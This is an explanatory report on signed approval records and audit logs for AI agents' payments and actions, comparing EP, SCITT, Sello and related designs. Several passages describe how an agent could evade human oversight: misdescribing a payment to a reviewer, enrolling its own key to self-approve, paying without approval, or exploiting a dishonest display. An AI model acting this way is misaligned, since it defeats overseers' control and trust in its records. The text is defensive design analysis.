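Any exception therefore has to be written into the rules. For example, a company might allow a suspected duplicate payment to go ahead if both the controller and the treasurer sign. This seems like the right design, because it requires someone to decide in advance which safeguards can be bypassed and by whom. But the resulting record looks much like an ordinary approval. The company should make EP's optional statement of why the agent asked for approval compulsory for these payments, since it can identify the rule that blocked the payment and so help auditors find these cases.

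Sharif's log can also identify the rule, in an optional field of a decision entry. The field for the original action fits less well, because the rule stopped the agent from paying and there would have been no payment to record without the controller's intervention.

### Emergencies

Sometimes there is no time to collect every signature. Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers proposes at 3 a.m. to shut down a database that an intruder is copying. The rules require two engineers to approve, but only one answers the phone.

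Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records, and many solve it with "break-glass" access, named after the pane over a fire alarm. A doctor who isn't on a patient's care team can open the record in an emergency, typically after giving a reason, and the hospital later checks whether the access was justified. System administrators likewise keep emergency accounts for when the normal login system is down, and good practice is to investigate every use.

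A company could write a comparable rule for its agents. One engineer's signature would be enough in an emergency, but the approval might expire after five minutes so nobody could keep it for later. The engineer would have to state a reason, and the software would immediately alert a second person. That person would review the decision by the next working day and sign a new record containing a verdict and the digest of the emergency approval.

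The review shouldn't make it look as though two people had approved the shutdown in advance. If the reviewer disagrees, the company can restart the database or use any other remedy still available. The software should also list missing reviews as overdue, because otherwise people will soon stop doing them.

Neither Schrock's draft nor HARP's post describes an emergency procedure. HARP denies execution whenever a check fails, and its post says this is not a trade-off between security and availability. In EP, a company could write the emergency rule as a separate policy that requires fewer signatures. The signed context would include that policy's digest, so an auditor could tell which policy the engineer had used.

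Payments are a poor fit for emergency approval. A criminal who wants $48,200 sent to the account ending in 4417 will also say it's urgent, and a review the next morning may be too late to get the money back. Letting one person stop or refuse a payment is usually much safer, because the company can still pay later.

### Reasons

The controller refused proposal A because of a duplicate line, but EP describes no field for recording that reason in a refusal. The format's six reason codes cover why the agent asked for approval, not why the controller refused. HARP's decision fields don't include a reason either. Sharif's override field includes a free-text reason, as does Schrock's withdrawal statement, where it may be left empty.

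A company that adds its own field can use fixed codes, free text or both. Codes are easy to count. If "wrong bank details" appears twelve times in a month, somebody should find out where the agent gets its account numbers. Free text lets the controller record details that a code like "wrong amount" leaves out, such as that invoice 7731 charged twice for the same item.

Reviewers can also disclose too much in free text. One might write that a named colleague missed an error because he was off sick, and the record could then go to an auditor, an insurer and the supplier's lawyers. If the reviewer's signature covers that sentence, nobody can black out the name without invalidating the signature. Schrock recommends codes and rule identifiers over free text for the agent's comments wherever they are enough, and the same advice makes sense for reviewers.

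Sharif handles a deletion request by replacing the entire entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the entry's place in the log and its old hash but not its contents. Deleting one sentence this way also deletes the rest of the override. A company could instead have the controller sign a code and a salted digest of her comment, and store the comment and its salt elsewhere. It could then delete the comment and salt and keep the signed decision.

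Reviewers can fill in a menu or a text box without thinking. A hurried reviewer may pick "duplicate" every time because it is at the top of the menu, or type "per policy" whenever a text box is compulsory. It would probably help to ask for a reason only when the reviewer overrides something, and to leave the menu without a default choice. The company can also check a sample of reasons against the documents. For example, it can easily test the controller's claim about invoice 7731 by checking whether the same 5,400-dollar line appears twice.

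## What a valid signature proves

Suppose the insurer has the signed record for invoice 7731 and every check on it passes. The company says this proves that the controller approved the payment, but "approved" covers several claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Where cryptography stops |
|---|---|---|
| This key signed this digest | The payment details, the signature and the public key | It settles this claim, if the key stayed secret |
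| The controller used the key | Enrolment records, and who had her device and PIN | It shows that someone unlocked the key, not who |
| She saw the true details | Evidence of what her screen showed | It can cover the data sent to the screen, not the picture on it |
| She understood them | Her own account, the time she took, tests of reviewers | It can't help |
| She decided freely and well | Witnesses, messages, the invoice and the order | It can't detect pressure, but can prove that a payment meets a written rule |

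Gervais makes a similar distinction for biometric checks. Recognising a person's face, establishing that a living person took part and confirming what that person decided each require separate evidence. Gervais adds that even a well-designed process can't prove that the person understood the decision, made it without coercion or chose wisely.

### The key and the digest

Cryptographers call a signature method secure if an attacker with realistic computing power has at most a negligible chance of forging a valid signature on a new message. The definition assumes that the attacker has the public key and can get signatures on as many other messages of his choosing as he likes. If the method is secure, a thief who has collected a thousand of the controller's old approvals still can't forge the controller's signature on invoice 7731.

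Because the signature covers only a digest, it must also be infeasible to find two messages with the same digest. If an agent could prepare two payment orders with the same digest, one to the real supplier and one to a thief, the controller's signature on the first would be equally valid for the second. Finding such a pair is easier than matching one given digest, since each new attempt can match any earlier one. For SHA-256 it should still take about 2^128 attempts. A million machines that each computed a trillion digests a second would need around ten trillion years.

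These two properties support the weakest claim in the table. If the payment service recomputes every digest and the signature passes, but the controller's key never signed for this payment, then someone must have forged a signature or found two inputs with the same digest. Nobody is known to be able to do either, but neither property has a complete mathematical proof. Confidence in them comes from years of failed attacks. Attacks have succeeded against some older functions. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same digest under SHA-1, a predecessor of SHA-256.

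### The rules around the signature

A signature alone doesn't stop a company from using one approval twice or letting an agent approve its own proposal. Schrock therefore requires every implementation of EP to follow five rules:

- *ConsumeOnce*: a request reaches a final state at most once, and the system rejects any second use.
- *BindingMatch*: a signature counts only for the context it covers, and therefore for one proposed action.
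- *TerminalIrreversibility*: nothing can reopen a request that has ended.
- *SelfApprovalImpossible*: whoever proposed the action can't be an approver, and nobody fills two approver places.
- *NoBypassWrite*: a request becomes COMMITTED only through the full sequence, and an executing system that follows the draft may not act without verifying this.

In the July draft, ConsumeOnce applied "globally", a claim that the August version drops.

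The EMILIA project maintains models of these rules in TLA+ and Alloy, two languages for describing a system precisely enough for software to check. A TLA+ model describes the system's possible states and the steps between them, and a checker typically searches those states for one that breaks a rule. To check the single-use rule, it would try many orders of signing, paying and resubmitting, including some that no tester would think of. An Alloy model describes objects and their relations, and Alloy's software searches all arrangements up to a chosen size for a counterexample.

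According to Schrock, these models establish that, within the modelled system, nobody can replay an approval, approve their own action, bypass the sequence or commit a request with too few signatures. A separate Alloy model of approver groups shows that no human or key can fill two places. "Human" here presumably means an identity in the model, so the proof doesn't cover someone who has enrolled twice.

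The TLA+ and Alloy models don't yet cover the directory of approvers, the signed summaries of the log, the agent's stated reason or the step in which a passkey signs the context's digest. The missing passkey step matters for BindingMatch because the models can show that the system handles a correctly bound signature properly, but not that the passkey procedure produces one. Schrock also writes that the models prove nothing about an AI model's behaviour or about a compromised computer.

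NoBypassWrite is the easiest rule to misread because it depends on how the company installs EP. If only intermediate software checks approvals, an operator who controls that software's code can bypass the check. In the weakest arrangement, payments run independently and EP only produces records for audit. The agent could then pay invoice 7731 without approval, and no record would wrongly become COMMITTED. Schrock says the most common overclaim in the field is confusing a proof of the protocol with a proof about a particular installation.

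EMILIA has also used Tamarin, a tool that assumes an attacker can read, change and replay every message on the network. Its main Tamarin model combines two approvals, withdrawal of authority, single use and execution, and all ten of its named properties hold. When the modellers deliberately removed the single-use step, Tamarin found a replay attack. When they removed the exact check of the registry of authority, it found an attack using out-of-date information. These results are reassuring because they show that the model can reveal an attack when either protection is missing.

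The Tamarin work assumes perfect signatures and does not model the software that reads payment data, arithmetic on amounts, clock accuracy or collusion between approvers. A smaller Tamarin model covers only the case where there are exactly two approvers and both must sign, so its results do not apply to a company that accepts signatures from any two of three approvers.

The code could also differ from the models. Schrock reports one verifier for the file that the payment service receives before paying, and its 27 test cases come from the same repository. EMILIA Protocol's website lists an outside cryptographic review as "pending pilot funding".

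### Analyses of similar protocols

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin on ASU, their own system, in which a passkey also signs a digest of the agent's request. They checked 53 statements about ASU and several weaker designs, and every result came out as they expected, including the intended failures. The most useful part is their list of three assumptions:

- The reviewer decides from the trusted details on the screen and ignores the agent's explanation.
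- Only the real holder of a device can enrol a user's first key.
- The page that requests the signature shows the same action that it asks the device to sign.

They then removed each assumption in turn, and Tamarin found an attack every time. If the reviewer relies on the agent's explanation, the agent can describe a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice". If anyone can enrol the first key, the agent can enrol one itself and approve its own requests. If the page is malicious, it can display one action and have the phone sign another.

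If enrolment was controlled, a valid signature proves that the user's device signed this exact digest, even if the explanation was misleading and the page was dishonest. Proving that the user approved the action requires all three assumptions. Kodathala and colleagues therefore claim non-repudiation only for the key unless the page is honest. They tested no human reviewers, so their proof doesn't show how often people ignore an agent's explanation.

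*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), by ASU's designers Jiang, Yu and colleagues, examines four protocols that other organisations designed, including Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed mandates. Of the 86 cases tested, 46 reproduced known problems or served to calibrate the method, and 40 were previously undocumented inconsistencies. The analysis assumes that signatures are secure and that honest parties protect their keys, so an attacker could exploit these inconsistencies without forging anything.

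For example, the specification for x402, a protocol for paying for web resources, lets a seller deliver while a customer's payment over the Cardano blockchain is still waiting for confirmation. The blockchain can later drop the payment, leaving the seller with neither the goods nor the money, even though every message up to that point was valid. When the researchers changed the model so that delivery had to wait for confirmation, they could prove with Tamarin that no seller delivered early.

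Similarly, a genuine approval and a valid payment order for invoice 7731 don't prove that the money arrived or that the supplier delivered. Jiang and colleagues caution that their proofs compare models, not deployed software. They did, however, back ten representative findings with working demonstrations, tests of published code and data formats, or executable traces.

### Who used the key

Only the company's directory ties the public key to the controller. Each entry in EP's directory contains an identifier, a public key, the key's type and validity dates, and the person's roles, but no proof that the identifier belongs to a particular human.

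A thief may therefore find it easier to attack the enrolment process than the signature. He could call the IT helpdesk pretending to be the controller, claim to have lost her phone and ask to register a new one. If the helpdesk agrees, his passkey goes into the directory under her name. His phone is a genuine device, so it will pass hardware attestation, and every approval he signs will verify as hers.

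The company should take at least as much care over a new key as over a large payment. For example, whoever countersigns the directory entry could first check the controller's identity in person. ASU requires a one-time code, delivered through a separate channel, before a user can enrol their first passkey. Replacement keys should get the same care, because a strict first enrolment is of little use if anyone can get a replacement by phone. The company should also keep the evidence from each enrolment. When the controller changes phones, EP closes her old entry and adds a new one, but a verifier uses the entry that was valid when the approval request went out. The insurer may therefore ask about an enrolment from years ago.

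AP2 depends on similar trust. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, states that a mandate created on the user's approval screen represents the user's authorisation only if the verifier either validates the user's own credential or trusts the agent provider responsible for the screen. In the second case, the verifier is again relying on the operator's word.

Even if a key was properly enrolled, it may be unclear who used it. As Gervais points out, WebAuthn's user-verification flag doesn't show whether the device checked a PIN, a password or a biometric. A company that has only this flag shouldn't claim that the controller approved invoice 7731 with her fingerprint. To show that nobody else approved it, the company would need evidence such as a rule against sharing PINs, a device with only one user, and records of where she and the device were.

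A biometric match may not show that the person meant to do anything. Gervais cites NIST's guidance that a front-facing camera can capture a face during ordinary use of a device, so the system also needs a deliberate act, such as tapping a button. Even that act shows only that the person meant to log in.

### What the screen showed

A passkey doesn't display what it signs, so an intruder can deceive the controller by altering the page that asks for her signature. The altered page could show the supplier's usual account, ending in 2093, but send her phone the digest for a payment to the intruder's account, ending in 4417. When she touches the sensor, the payment service receives a valid signature for the payment to the intruder. Something similar happened in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose signers approved a transaction after seeing false details on their screens.

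Schrock calls this the gravest risk in the protocol. The July draft said a company could later prove any difference between what the screen showed and what the system executed, because the record contains the full action. But the record for invoice 7731 would contain only the account ending in 4417, which received the money, and would not show that the controller saw an account ending in 2093. The August draft drops this claim and credits Arun Thallapelly, who works on a related format, with pointing out that nobody can later check what a screen showed unless the evidence covers it.

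Schrock sets out three remedies. The simplest is for the app to build the display from the exact data it hashes, not a separate description. This prevents an agent from misleading the controller by misdescribing the payment, but a compromised app can still break the rule.

The display also has to show every difference that matters. The proof for ASU assumes that two different requests never produce the same screen, and Kodathala and colleagues test their software for this. A screen that shows only "account ending in 4417" would fail, because roughly one account in 10,000 has the same last four digits, and a thief who keeps trying might obtain one. The controller's screen should show the whole number and say whether it matches the account on file.

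For high-value payments, Schrock also wants the company to register a display template as part of the payment rule. The controller already signs the rule's digest, so her signature would also cover the template. Nobody could remove the account number from the template without changing the digest, and an auditor could later see what the app should have displayed. But an intruder who controls the app might ignore the template.

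The strongest of the three remedies is a second screen that the approval system's operator doesn't control. The payment service could, for example, send the amount and account directly to the controller's phone while she reads the request on her laptop. The intruder would have to falsify both messages, or hope she doesn't compare them. This works less well if she reads both on one phone, since malware there could change both.

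EP can also preserve evidence of the display. The app computes a digest of the content it presents and includes it in the context that the controller signs. A payment service that requires this evidence refuses the approval if the evidence is missing, doesn't match the payment or comes from a source it doesn't trust. The insurer can then examine the evidence, but it covers only the data that the app prepared. Schrock acknowledges that this doesn't prove the data appeared on the physical screen.

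*Secure Payment Confirmation*, a draft web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, has the browser display the payment details. According to Gervais, the party relying on the signature, such as a bank, checks that the signed payment data matches the transaction it expects. The specification explicitly covers the case where a merchant gives the bank one amount and the browser another. If the bank expects 84,200 dollars but the customer confirmed 48,200, the check fails.

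In EP's basic procedure, the controller has to trust the approval app's display. With Secure Payment Confirmation she would trust the browser instead, which is probably an improvement when the approval page comes from the company under suspicion. She would still depend on the operating system and the screen. The standard is also specific to payments, and an engineer who approves the deletion of a database has no amount or payee to confirm.

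### Understanding and judgement

Even a perfect display doesn't prove that the controller read it. The record includes the time of the request and the stated time of the signature. A three-second gap suggests that she didn't review the invoice, while a ten-minute gap could mean that she read it carefully or was doing something else. Schrock recommends that companies monitor signing times and refusal rates and, with reviewers' consent, run drills in which the screen doesn't match the action. Drills can show how attentive reviewers generally are, but not whether the controller paid attention to invoice 7731.

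Her signature also looks the same if her manager stood behind her and told her to sign. Requiring a second approver makes fraud harder but, as Schrock acknowledges, doesn't rule out coercion. An investigator could at least start from the signed records, which identify the keys involved.

Gabbay (2026) points out in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* that a signature certifies that the sender knew a certain key, but not that an action is correct. Part of a good decision can be written as a formal rule that software can check, and Gabbay proposes that an agent attach a cryptographic proof that its action meets such a rule.

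The method turns the rule into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false. "A equals B" becomes (A − B)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero, while "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose the rule is that the amount must match the order, here 42,800 dollars, and that the account must match the one on file, here the account ending in 4417. Using only the last four digits to keep the numbers small, the proposed payment of 48,200 dollars gives:

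(48,200 − 42,800)² + (4,417 − 4,417)² = 29,160,000

The result isn't zero, so the payment breaks the rule. For a payment that passes, the payment service can check a cryptographic proof instead of repeating the whole calculation. Some proof systems also keep the private data used in the calculation hidden from the service.

Gabbay cautions that such a proof doesn't show that the rule is the right one. If the account on file belongs to a thief, paying him the right amount gives exactly zero.

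### What the signer can still deny

Non-repudiation requires a key that only the signer could have used. Some systems instead protect records with a secret key that two parties share. If the controller and the company both had such a key, either could have produced the code on the approval, and the insurer couldn't tell which did. When Kodathala and colleagues replaced the passkey in their model with a shared key, only non-repudiation failed among the main properties. Schrock bans shared keys from every step that an outsider has to verify.

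If only the controller has the passkey, she can't credibly say that the company changed the amount after she signed. She can still say that the company enrolled someone else's key in her name, that a colleague knew her PIN, that the screen showed another account or that her manager forced her. The signature doesn't refute any of these claims, so the insurer has to look at other evidence.

She can also say that someone stole her key and backdated the approval. An ordinary signature doesn't prove when someone made it, because the signer's own software supplies the time. A thief who gets the key in November can sign an approval dated October. A dishonest controller could leak her own key and blame a thief for a payment she regrets. A key locked inside a hardware device is much harder to leak.

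One of EMILIA's Tamarin results covers part of this problem. If a verifier accepted an approval before the key was exposed, the signature and the user check must have come before the exposure too. This helps a payment service that accepted the approval before paying and can prove when it did so, but not an insurer who first sees the record a year later, after a theft. Schrock says the insurer would need independent evidence of the order of events, such as an outside timestamp or a signed log summary that someone else had already accepted. If the answer depends on that order and the evidence is missing, the result must be INDETERMINATE.

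## How signed records are checked afterwards

A year after the payment, the company sends the insurer the Trust Receipt for invoice 7731. The approval software created this record once the payment service had accepted the approval. Schrock's July draft gives a procedure for checking such a receipt offline. The insurer also needs the log's public key, and either the digest that summarises the company's directory of approvers or the controller's public key. It shouldn't take these from the same email as the receipt, because anyone can invent a receipt, a log and a set of keys that all match.

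### Checking one receipt

For invoice 7731, the insurer's software does the following:

1. It puts the payment details into canonical form, hashes them and compares the result with the action hash in the receipt. It then hashes the context that the controller signed, and checks that the context includes the same action hash and the digest of the payment rule.
2. It checks the signature with the controller's public key and looks for the flag showing that her device checked a PIN or biometric. The directory must list her key as valid at 14:00:00, when the request went out.
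3. It checks that the agent isn't among the approvers, that nobody appears twice and that there are enough signatures.
4. It checks the times. The controller signed at 14:09:30 and the system marked the approval as used at 14:10:05, so both times fall between 14:00:00 and 14:15:00.
5. It checks a short proof that the receipt is in the company's log.

Step 3 takes the required number of signatures from the receipt itself, so a receipt would still pass if the approval software asked for one signature when the company's rule required two. The insurer should therefore get the old text of the rule, confirm that its digest matches the one in the receipt, and read it.

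A failed step doesn't prove fraud, because a bug in the software that writes the canonical form would also produce a mismatch. But until somebody explains the failure, the insurer has no good reason to rely on the receipt.

### Comparing the receipt with the payment

A receipt can pass every verification step even if the bank never sent the money or sent it to the wrong account. Schrock (2026), in *The EMILIA Protocol*, treats evidence of authorisation and evidence of the outcome as separate layers, and the insurer has to compare them.

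The insurer should get the payment entry directly from the bank. The amount and currency are easy to compare. The receipt contains only a salted hash of the account number, so the insurer recomputes the hash using the full number from the bank and the salt from the company. If the hashes match, the money went to the account in the approval signed with the controller's key, rather than to another account ending in 4417. The insurer also checks that the bank sent the payment only once and after 14:10:05.

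If the receipt is for 42,800 dollars and the bank sent 48,200, either the payment service didn't compare the order with the approval or the agent bypassed the service. In the email fraud, the receipt matches the payment because the controller approved the thief's account and the bank paid it, so the insurer would have to find out how the account number got into the agent's request.

Sharif's log is designed for a similar comparison. When a high-risk system makes a payment, the draft requires one record beforehand of the decision to allow it and another afterwards of the result. Together they help spot an approved payment that failed, but both usually come from the company's side, so they don't replace the bank's entry.

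### Hash chains

The insurer also wants to know whether the company has changed any records since October. A *hash chain*, in which every record contains the digest of the record before it, can make changes visible.

Suppose a log uses the toy hash from earlier and holds three payments, of 300, 48,200 and 1,250 dollars. Each payment's digest is the remainder when the previous digest plus the amount is divided by 33, which gives 3, 23 and 19. If someone later changes the second amount to 42,800, its digest becomes 2 and the third digest becomes 31, even though the third payment hasn't changed. In Sharif's design, the checking software recomputes each digest from the first record onwards and flags the log as tampered with if any digest doesn't match. It also checks that no record has an earlier time than the one before it.

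A forger who controls the whole log can get around this by replacing the old digests with 2 and 31. The chain is useful only if someone else has kept a later digest, such as the original 19. Sharif recommends storing a digest of each finished session in a separate system that allows only additions.

Chains are also slow to check, because the insurer needs data from every record between the one in question and the latest digest. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a system that records what agents do on a person's own computer. PunkGo uses a different structure, partly for this reason.

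### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

That structure is a *Merkle tree*, which combines digests in pairs until only one is left. A log of eight records, numbered 0 to 7, looks like this:

```
                     root
               /              \
            0–3                4–7
           /    \             /    \
        0–1      2–3       4–5      6–7
        / \      / \       / \      / \
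       0   1    2   3     4   5    6   7
```

Each number in the bottom row stands for the digest of one record. Each entry above that row is the hash of the two digests directly below it. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of records, and Schrock calls this signed summary a *checkpoint*.

Suppose the receipt for invoice 7731 is record 5. To prove that it is in the log, the company gives the insurer the receipt and three digests. The insurer hashes the receipt and then works its way up:

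| The insurer has | The company supplies | The insurer computes |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of record 5 | Digest of record 4 | Digest for 4–5 |
| Digest for 4–5 | Digest for 6–7 | Digest for 4–7 |
| Digest for 4–7 | Digest for 0–3 | Root |

If the result equals the root in the signed checkpoint, record 5 is in the log, and the insurer has confirmed this without seeing the other seven records. The three digests are the inclusion proof. To pass off a false receipt as record 5, the company would need different data that produced the same root, which would require finding two inputs with the same digest.

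Each extra digest doubles the number of records a proof can cover. Sixteen digests cover up to 65,536 records and 17 cover up to 131,072, so a proof for a log of 90,210 records needs at most 17. Schrock's sample receipt, number 88,412 in a log of that size, would need only 16 because the tree isn't full and some branches on the right are shorter. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so 17 digests take up 544 bytes. Zhang reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 digests, for a log of 10,000 entries.

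Schrock adds a rule that a proof containing no digests is valid only if the log has exactly one record, since that record's digest is then the root. Without the rule, someone could forge a checkpoint for a log of 90,210 records using the digest of a single false receipt as the root.

Merkle trees can also show that nobody has changed the log's earlier records. If the insurer kept the checkpoint from October, when the log had 90,210 records, it can later ask for a *consistency proof*, another short list of digests, which shows that today's longer log still begins with the same 90,210 records in the same order. Without an old checkpoint, the insurer has nothing to compare the current log with. Zhang concedes that someone with full administrator rights on the computer could stop PunkGo, edit the stored data and build a new tree.

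### Shared secrets, timestamps and witnesses

Some logs protect their entries with codes made from a shared secret key, usually with HMAC, instead of digital signatures. These codes help the company detect tampering by an intruder who got into the database but never found the key.

A log authenticated with a shared key doesn't help the insurer, because the key can't show who made an entry. Even if the company hands over the key, the codes would still match if the company had written the entire log that morning. Schrock warns that whoever keeps such a log "can rewrite its own history undetectably".

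A log with a public-key signature is better, since the insurer can check it without being able to forge it. But if the company holds the private key, it can still rewrite the log and sign the new version.

A *trusted timestamp* limits how late it can do so. The company sends a digest to an outside authority, which adds the current time and signs both without seeing the record. The signature proves that the data existed by that time, though the data may be much older. A thief who steals the controller's key in November and backdates an approval can't get an October timestamp for it. Sharif's format has an optional field for these timestamps, and EU law gives some kinds a special legal status.

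Racioppi proposes timestamping one Merkle root for a whole batch of records, which is cheaper than timestamping each one but leaves records unprotected until the batch is timestamped. If invoice 7731 is approved at 14:10 and the company gets its timestamp at midnight, somebody has almost ten hours to change or remove the approval record. Racioppi acknowledges this gap and suggests more frequent timestamps or signatures from a second party.

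Even timestamps at short intervals don't stop the company from keeping two logs. It could get timestamps for both, then show the auditor the log that includes the controller's refusal and the insurer the one without it. *Witnesses* make this harder. A witness is an independent organisation that signs a checkpoint after checking that it extends the last one it signed. If the insurer accepts only checkpoints with enough witness signatures, the company would have to persuade witnesses to sign two conflicting histories. Schrock recommends using witnesses or having independent operators compare checkpoints. Witnesses don't normally check whether the records are true, so a false record can enter the log and stay there with valid signatures.

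### Outside logs and receipts from the recipient

The company could also let somebody else run the log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for this called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Unlike EP, SCITT has the approval of the IETF, which published it on its standards track in June 2026.

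In SCITT, the company sends its signed record to a *transparency service*. The service checks the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the record to its log and returns a signed receipt with an inclusion proof. It must also log the policy so an auditor can later repeat the checks the service should have made. The service must not drop or reorder logged records, and everyone with access must see the same sequence.

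The SCITT standard deals mainly with software supply chains, where a typical record might list a program's components. But the service can store records without interpreting them, and Schrock says a SCITT log could hold EP receipts. A registered record can still be false. Birkholz and colleagues say that transparency can't stop signers from being dishonest, but does hold them accountable.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the design for AI agents. The company running the agent signs a record of each consequential action after it happens, and an independent custodian keeps the log. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in what the agent does. Emirdag considers the guarantees void if the company and the custodian are the same organisation. If the two collude, they can invent or suppress records. The custodian rejects any record that the company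 captured more than 300 seconds before sending it, but the company supplies the capture time and could get around this limit by stating a later one. The proposal is an Internet-Draft that expires on 15 October 2026.

A record in such a log is still the company's own account of what its agent did. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives the agent's request signs a receipt for it. For invoice 7731, the bank would sign a receipt with the time, the result, and digests of the request and its answer. It would encrypt the receipt so that only the company could read it, and publish it in a public log. The bank gets the encryption key from the signed access token that the agent presents, which prevents the agent from substituting its own key. The company later finds its receipts by searching the log for a hash of the token.

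If the company and the bank disagree about what the agent ordered, the bank's receipt is better evidence than the company's log, because the company can't forge it. But the receipt doesn't show that anyone approved the payment, so the insurer still needs the controller's signature. Ideally it would have both, with her signed approval in a log that the company doesn't run.

Sello has practical problems as well. Because the receipts are encrypted to the company, the insurer can read them only if the company cooperates. Figuera suggests encrypting a copy to a regulator too, but hasn't built this. If the company loses its private key, nobody can read the old receipts. The bank could also collude with the company and sign a false receipt. Most importantly, services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. This may not matter much for payments, since banks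 already send statements. Receipts would probably add more where a service provides no independent record of what the agent asked it to do.

### Missing records

If the agent paid invoice 7731 without asking anyone, the log contains no approval to check. The other signatures in the log remain valid, and checking them does not reveal the missing approval.

Numbering the records can reveal that some are missing. In Emirdag's log, each record's number must be one higher than the last, so deleting record 5 leaves a gap between 4 and 6. Emirdag argues that a gap would expose suppression even if an attacker controlled the software that captures the records. This is true only if the missing record had a number. The draft lets the custodian number records as they arrive, and if the custodian does this, a record that the company never sends leaves no gap.

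Deleting the most recent records doesn't leave a gap in the log, so Sharif recommends ending every session with a closing record, which can include the number of records. A log that stops without one needs an explanation, such as a crash.

The log might also contain a record but not return it in a search. Figuera gives the example of a log that has twenty receipts but returns only ten, all of which pass every check. The owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log, by using several independent logs, or by requiring the log to sign a statement that its answer is complete. Sello's first version does not guarantee complete results, and the public log it uses may not support searches by token without extra software.

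Auditors should therefore start from the payments and look for the approvals. Suppose an auditor asks the bank for every payment over 25,000 dollars in October and gets a list of 412. She looks for an approval with matching details for each one and finds 409. The remaining three need an explanation, even if the other 409 signatures are all valid. Schrock likewise argues that where a rule requires approval, the lack of a valid receipt is itself evidence that someone bypassed the control. Matching is more reliable when each payment carries a reference, like the digest in Toraman's format, because a company may pay the same supplier the same amount every month.

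The auditor also has to check that no two payments rely on the same approval. Matching won't find payments that someone has split to avoid the rule. Two payments of 24,100 dollars add up to the total of invoice 7731, but neither is over 25,000, so neither appears on her list. She can look for split payments by adding up all payments to each supplier over a few days.

Payments are easier to check because the bank keeps its own list. If an agent deletes files on the company's server, the only list of deletions may be the server's log, which the company also controls. Figuera admits that an owner who finds no Sello receipts can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted where no service was issuing them. One idea, also only a proposal, is to have certain services send signed receipts at regular intervals, whether or not the agent contacts them, so that a missing receipt would be noticeable.

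Refusals need a different check because a refused request produces no payment to match against a record. In EP, an auditor can ask for the full list of one-time request numbers and check that each has a signed approval, a signed refusal or an expiry. If the controller refused invoice 7731 and someone deleted the refusal, its request number would have no matching record. This check works best if the company can't edit the list.

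### Revoked keys

Companies revoke keys for ordinary reasons, such as when a controller changes phones or leaves. Revoking a key shouldn't invalidate approvals the controller signed earlier. In Schrock's procedure, a receipt passes even if the company revoked the key an hour after the payment. Software must not describe such a receipt as "currently valid", because an offline check can't detect a later revocation. Anyone who needs to know about revocations has to get an up-to-date directory.

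Key theft is harder to deal with because a thief can backdate approvals. Figuera proposes ignoring the signer's date and comparing the time the key was revoked with the time the log accepted the record. The rule is for the keys of services that sign Sello receipts, but it would work for the controller's key too. Suppose a thief gets her phone and PIN at 10:00 on 3 November, and the company revokes the key at 16:00. The thief signs an approval dated 7 October. If it reaches the log at 17:00, the insurer rejects it despite the October date.

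But if it reaches the log at noon, it passes. Figuera accepts that the rule doesn't cover the hours between the theft and the revocation. The company could close the gap by backdating the revocation to 10:00, but a dishonest company could do the same to disown a genuine approval it regretted. The insurer should ask for separate evidence of the theft, such as a police report or the controller's call to the helpdesk.

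### Ageing algorithms

Companies may have to keep approval records for longer than the cryptography stays secure. *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)* (Schrock, 2026) lists retention periods of five years under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, and six years under both HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and a US securities rule. According to the draft, attackers may be able to break today's algorithms before such a period ends. For example, someone with a large enough quantum computer could work out the controller's private key from her public key and use it to sign a fake approval dated 2026.

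The usual remedy is for the company to get a new timestamp, made with a stronger algorithm, that covers the record and its old signature while the old algorithm is still secure. If the new timestamp dates from 2029, a forger who breaks the old algorithm in 2031 can forge the signature but not the timestamp. If the hash function is the weak part, the company has to hash the original records again with a new function. A new timestamp on the old digest wouldn't be enough, because it would apply equally to any forged record with the same digest.

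A log can also change algorithms partway through. In Emirdag's format, a special record marks the change, and the custodian keeps the old public keys to check earlier entries. The draft leaves the switch to quantum-resistant algorithms for a later version.

### Retention and privacy

Sharif recommends keeping records from systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk for at least 12 months, and records from other systems for at least six months. Under the six-month minimum, the company could have deleted its record of invoice 7731 in April 2027, half a year before the insurer asked for it. Six months seems too short for payment records. Emirdag's labels for retention periods go up to seven years.

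The company should also keep the old text of the payment rule and the salt for the account number, and delete them on the same schedule as the receipt.

Records are difficult to delete from a log that allows only additions. The company can treat a whole record like the controller's comments, putting only a salted digest in the log and keeping the record and salt elsewhere. SCITT permits this for records that are too sensitive to send to an outside service. If the company later erases the record and the salt, the digest stays in the log, and proofs for the other records still depend on it.

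In Emirdag's draft, the company replaces each sensitive detail in a payment record with a hash before signing the record. An authorised person who has the original value can check it against the hash. But the draft specifies ordinary SHA-256 and doesn't mention a salt, and an unsalted hash would be weak protection for an account number.

A log can reveal information even if its contents are hidden. Emirdag points out that the agent's identifier, the times and the record numbers show how often the agent acts. A competitor who could see these for the accounts-payable agent might notice that the company had stopped making large payments. Sello's public log has a similar weakness, since anyone can see which service signed each receipt. Restricting access reduces this risk but lets fewer outsiders check the log.

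### Checking the decisions themselves

Software can check every signature quickly. Figuera timed the checks on a laptop, using a simulated log and no network, and estimates that checking 100,000 Sello receipts would take about 32 seconds of processor time. EP receipts contain different data, but the calculations are similar enough that a company has no good reason to check only some EP receipts.

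To judge whether the controller should have approved a payment, a person has to read the invoice, compare it with the order and find out where the bank details came from. At ten minutes each, 100,000 decisions would take one person more than eight years of full-time work, so auditors re-examine a sample.

Suppose 1% of decisions are defective, meaning that a careful reviewer with the same information would have decided differently. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is sound is 0.99, and the chance that 300 are all sound is

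0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

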